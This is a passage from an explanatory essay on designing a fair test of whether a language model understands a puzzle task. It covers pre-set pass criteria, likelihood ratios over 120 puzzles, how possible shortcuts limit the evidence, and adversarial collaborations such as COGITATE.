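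She also has to set the number of attempts in advance. Lin notes that testing a model takes so little effort that a researcher can try dozens of wordings and settings and report only the one that gave the desired result. Without a limit, a critic or an enthusiast could keep testing until the model gave the result they wanted.

The last row prevents the most common way of protecting the claim from refutation, which is to reinterpret a pass after the test. If Ruth writes down beforehand that a pass would show the model keeps track of passengers, she can't say later that the puzzles only required bookkeeping. She may still believe that the model has no conscious grasp of anything, since her definition of understanding leaves consciousness out. A failure would support her causal claim, though not prove it, if her controls had ruled out the rival causes and the model's errors came mostly on the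 puzzles where the rules of thumb give wrong answers.

### What 120 puzzles can show

If a solver fails each puzzle with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of exactly k failures in 120 is C(120, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)¹²⁰⁻ᵏ, where C(120, k) is the number of ways to choose k of the 120 puzzles.

| Failures | Has the ability (p = 1%) | Lacks the ability (p = 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29.9% | 0.0003% |
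| 1 | 36.3% | 0.0043% |
| 2 | 21.8% | 0.0285% |
| Two or fewer | 88.0% | 0.033% |

A pass is therefore about 2,700 times as likely if the model has the ability as if it lacks it (88.0% divided by 0.033%). If Ruth had thought the two possibilities equally likely, she should now be more than 99.9% sure that the model has it. Twelve failures would be even stronger evidence that the model lacks the ability, favouring that conclusion by about 34 million to 1. Five failures would favour it by less than 2 to 1, which is too weak to settle the question, so Ruth left a range of results undecided.

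These figures assume that the test works as Ruth intended. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the puzzles are unclear enough to make any solver fail 10% of them. The probability of exactly twelve failures at that rate is about 12%. A model with the ability would then have a 0.2 × 12%, or 2.4%, chance of getting twelve wrong because of the wording. Its chance of doing so on clear puzzles is about 4 in a billion, which adds almost nothing. Twelve failures therefore favour "lacks it" by at most 12 to 2.4, or 5 to 1, instead of 34 million to 1.

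Doubt about the test also weakens the evidence from a pass. Suppose the wording is clear, but there is a 10% chance that some shortcut lets a model without the ability fail only 1% of the puzzles. Such a model then passes with probability 0.1 × 88.0% + 0.9 × 0.033%, or about 8.8%. Since a model with the ability passes 88.0% of the time, a pass favours the claim that the model has the ability by only about 10 to 1. If Ruth started at even odds, she should now be about 91% sure that it does.

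More puzzles of the same kind would hardly improve this:

| Puzzles | Most failures allowed | Odds from a pass, no doubts | Odds from a pass, 10% chance of a shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 1 | 64 to 1 | 8.8 to 1 |
| 120 | 2 | 2,700 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
| 240 | 4 | 3.6 million to 1 | 10 to 1 |

If the chance of a working shortcut is d, the odds from a pass can't rise much above 1/d, however many puzzles Ruth writes. With 60 puzzles, she is already close to that limit.

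Ruth would do better to reduce d. Suppose she asks someone else to write the second 120 puzzles, using a different kind of alteration, and thinks a shortcut that works on her own set has only a one-in-five chance of working on the new one. The chance of a shortcut that works on both is then 2%, and if the model passes both sets, the odds in favour of "has it" are about 50 to 1. When all 240 puzzles were of one kind, the odds were only 10 to 1. The doubt about wording is easier to remove. If 50 adults do all 120 puzzles and get only 1% wrong, the wording can hardly be making every solver fail 10%.

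The calculation also assumes that the puzzles are independent. If Ruth made 120 puzzles by changing the names in ten templates, much as GSM-Symbolic has many versions of each problem, she might have little more evidence than ten puzzles would give her. Lin warns against a similar mistake, analysing 1,000 answers from one model as if they came from 1,000 people. The ratio compares only the two possibilities that Ruth wrote down. If the model got 60 puzzles wrong, the ratio would overwhelmingly favour "lacks it", but neither error rate would fit, and she should look for another explanation.

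### Designing the test with an opponent

The 10% and 20% in these calculations are estimates, and people on different sides will estimate differently. Suppose Ruth thinks there is a 30% chance of a shortcut, while Omar, who thinks the model does keep track of passengers, puts it at 5%. A pass would favour "has it" by about 3 to 1 on her figure and 20 to 1 on his. They could argue about this after the test or work on the shortcut together beforehand. Ruth would describe the shortcuts she suspects, and Omar would write puzzles on which those shortcuts give the wrong answer.

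In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of competing theories design an experiment together and try to agree on which results would refute each theory, or at least make its supporters less confident (McQueen and Müller, 2026, *Theoretical adversarial collaboration*). The psychologist Daniel Kahneman promoted the idea as an alternative to the usual exchange of critique, reply and rejoinder. The first explicit example McQueen and Müller know of, from 1988, involved two teams that had obtained very different results about what happens when people help set their own goals.

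The largest example, COGITATE, compares two theories of consciousness. Global neuronal workspace theory links consciousness to the spread of information through large parts of the brain, while integrated information theory identifies it with a brain network's power to affect itself. According to Nautilus, the architects of both theories met with the researchers who would run the project to choose experiments that could tell the theories apart. The results announced in 2023 were mixed. The neuroscientist Christof Koch called them "a victory for science", but Quanta Magazine's *What a Contest of Consciousness Theories Really Proved* (2023) reports that some researchers thought the project had not meaningfully tested the differences between the theories. The team published its first experiment in 2025, and results from the second are still coming out.

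Agreeing on predictions isn't enough if Ruth or Omar could give one up without changing their view much. In Lakatos's terms, the prediction should follow from the hard core of each view, with as few extra assumptions as possible. Ruth's prediction about altered puzzles is a good one because if the model solves them without mistakes, she has little reason left to say that it loses track of passengers.

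Even a good test may not change anyone's mind. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, surveyed or interviewed 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations. Most said the work was harder than an ordinary collaboration, partly because the two sides had to agree on definitions and methods at the start, but serious conflicts were rare. Clear winners were also rare, and few people abandoned their original theory. One participant said of people's minds, "They just open them a little wider." Another discovered that a choice in their own team's analysis had partly caused the contradiction that started the dispute. The study included only people whose projects had been published or were nearly finished, so the typical experience may be worse.

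Language models can help design the test. *AI assists adversarial collaboration in debate on minority salience*, by Ungar, Bhatia and colleagues, describes a dispute about whether people overestimate the share of minority faces in a display. The opponents used language models to organise the information, structure the debate and suggest experiments. Ruth and Omar could do the same, but they shouldn't let Model M write its own puzzles, since it might produce the kinds it already solves. They could also ask a neutral person to keep the final puzzles secret and mark the answers. Many adversarial collaborations have used a mediator to keep the design and interpretation fair.

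Omar and Ruth may also disagree about what understanding is, and no set of puzzles will settle that. McQueen and Müller propose a separate procedure for disputes that experiments can't easily resolve, which they developed by examining each other's theories. The critic and the defender first agree on the main points of dispute and on what would change their minds. Before raising objections, the critic has to state the strongest version of the theory, and the defender checks it. The defender then answers the objections using only what the theory already contains. They continue until the critic admits that a new and non-obvious argument has met an objection, or the defender admits that the theory needs an addition. If Omar asks why keeping track of the passengers isn't enough, and Ruth can answer only by adding that nobody understands lifts without having ridden in one, she has changed her claim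 and has to say so.
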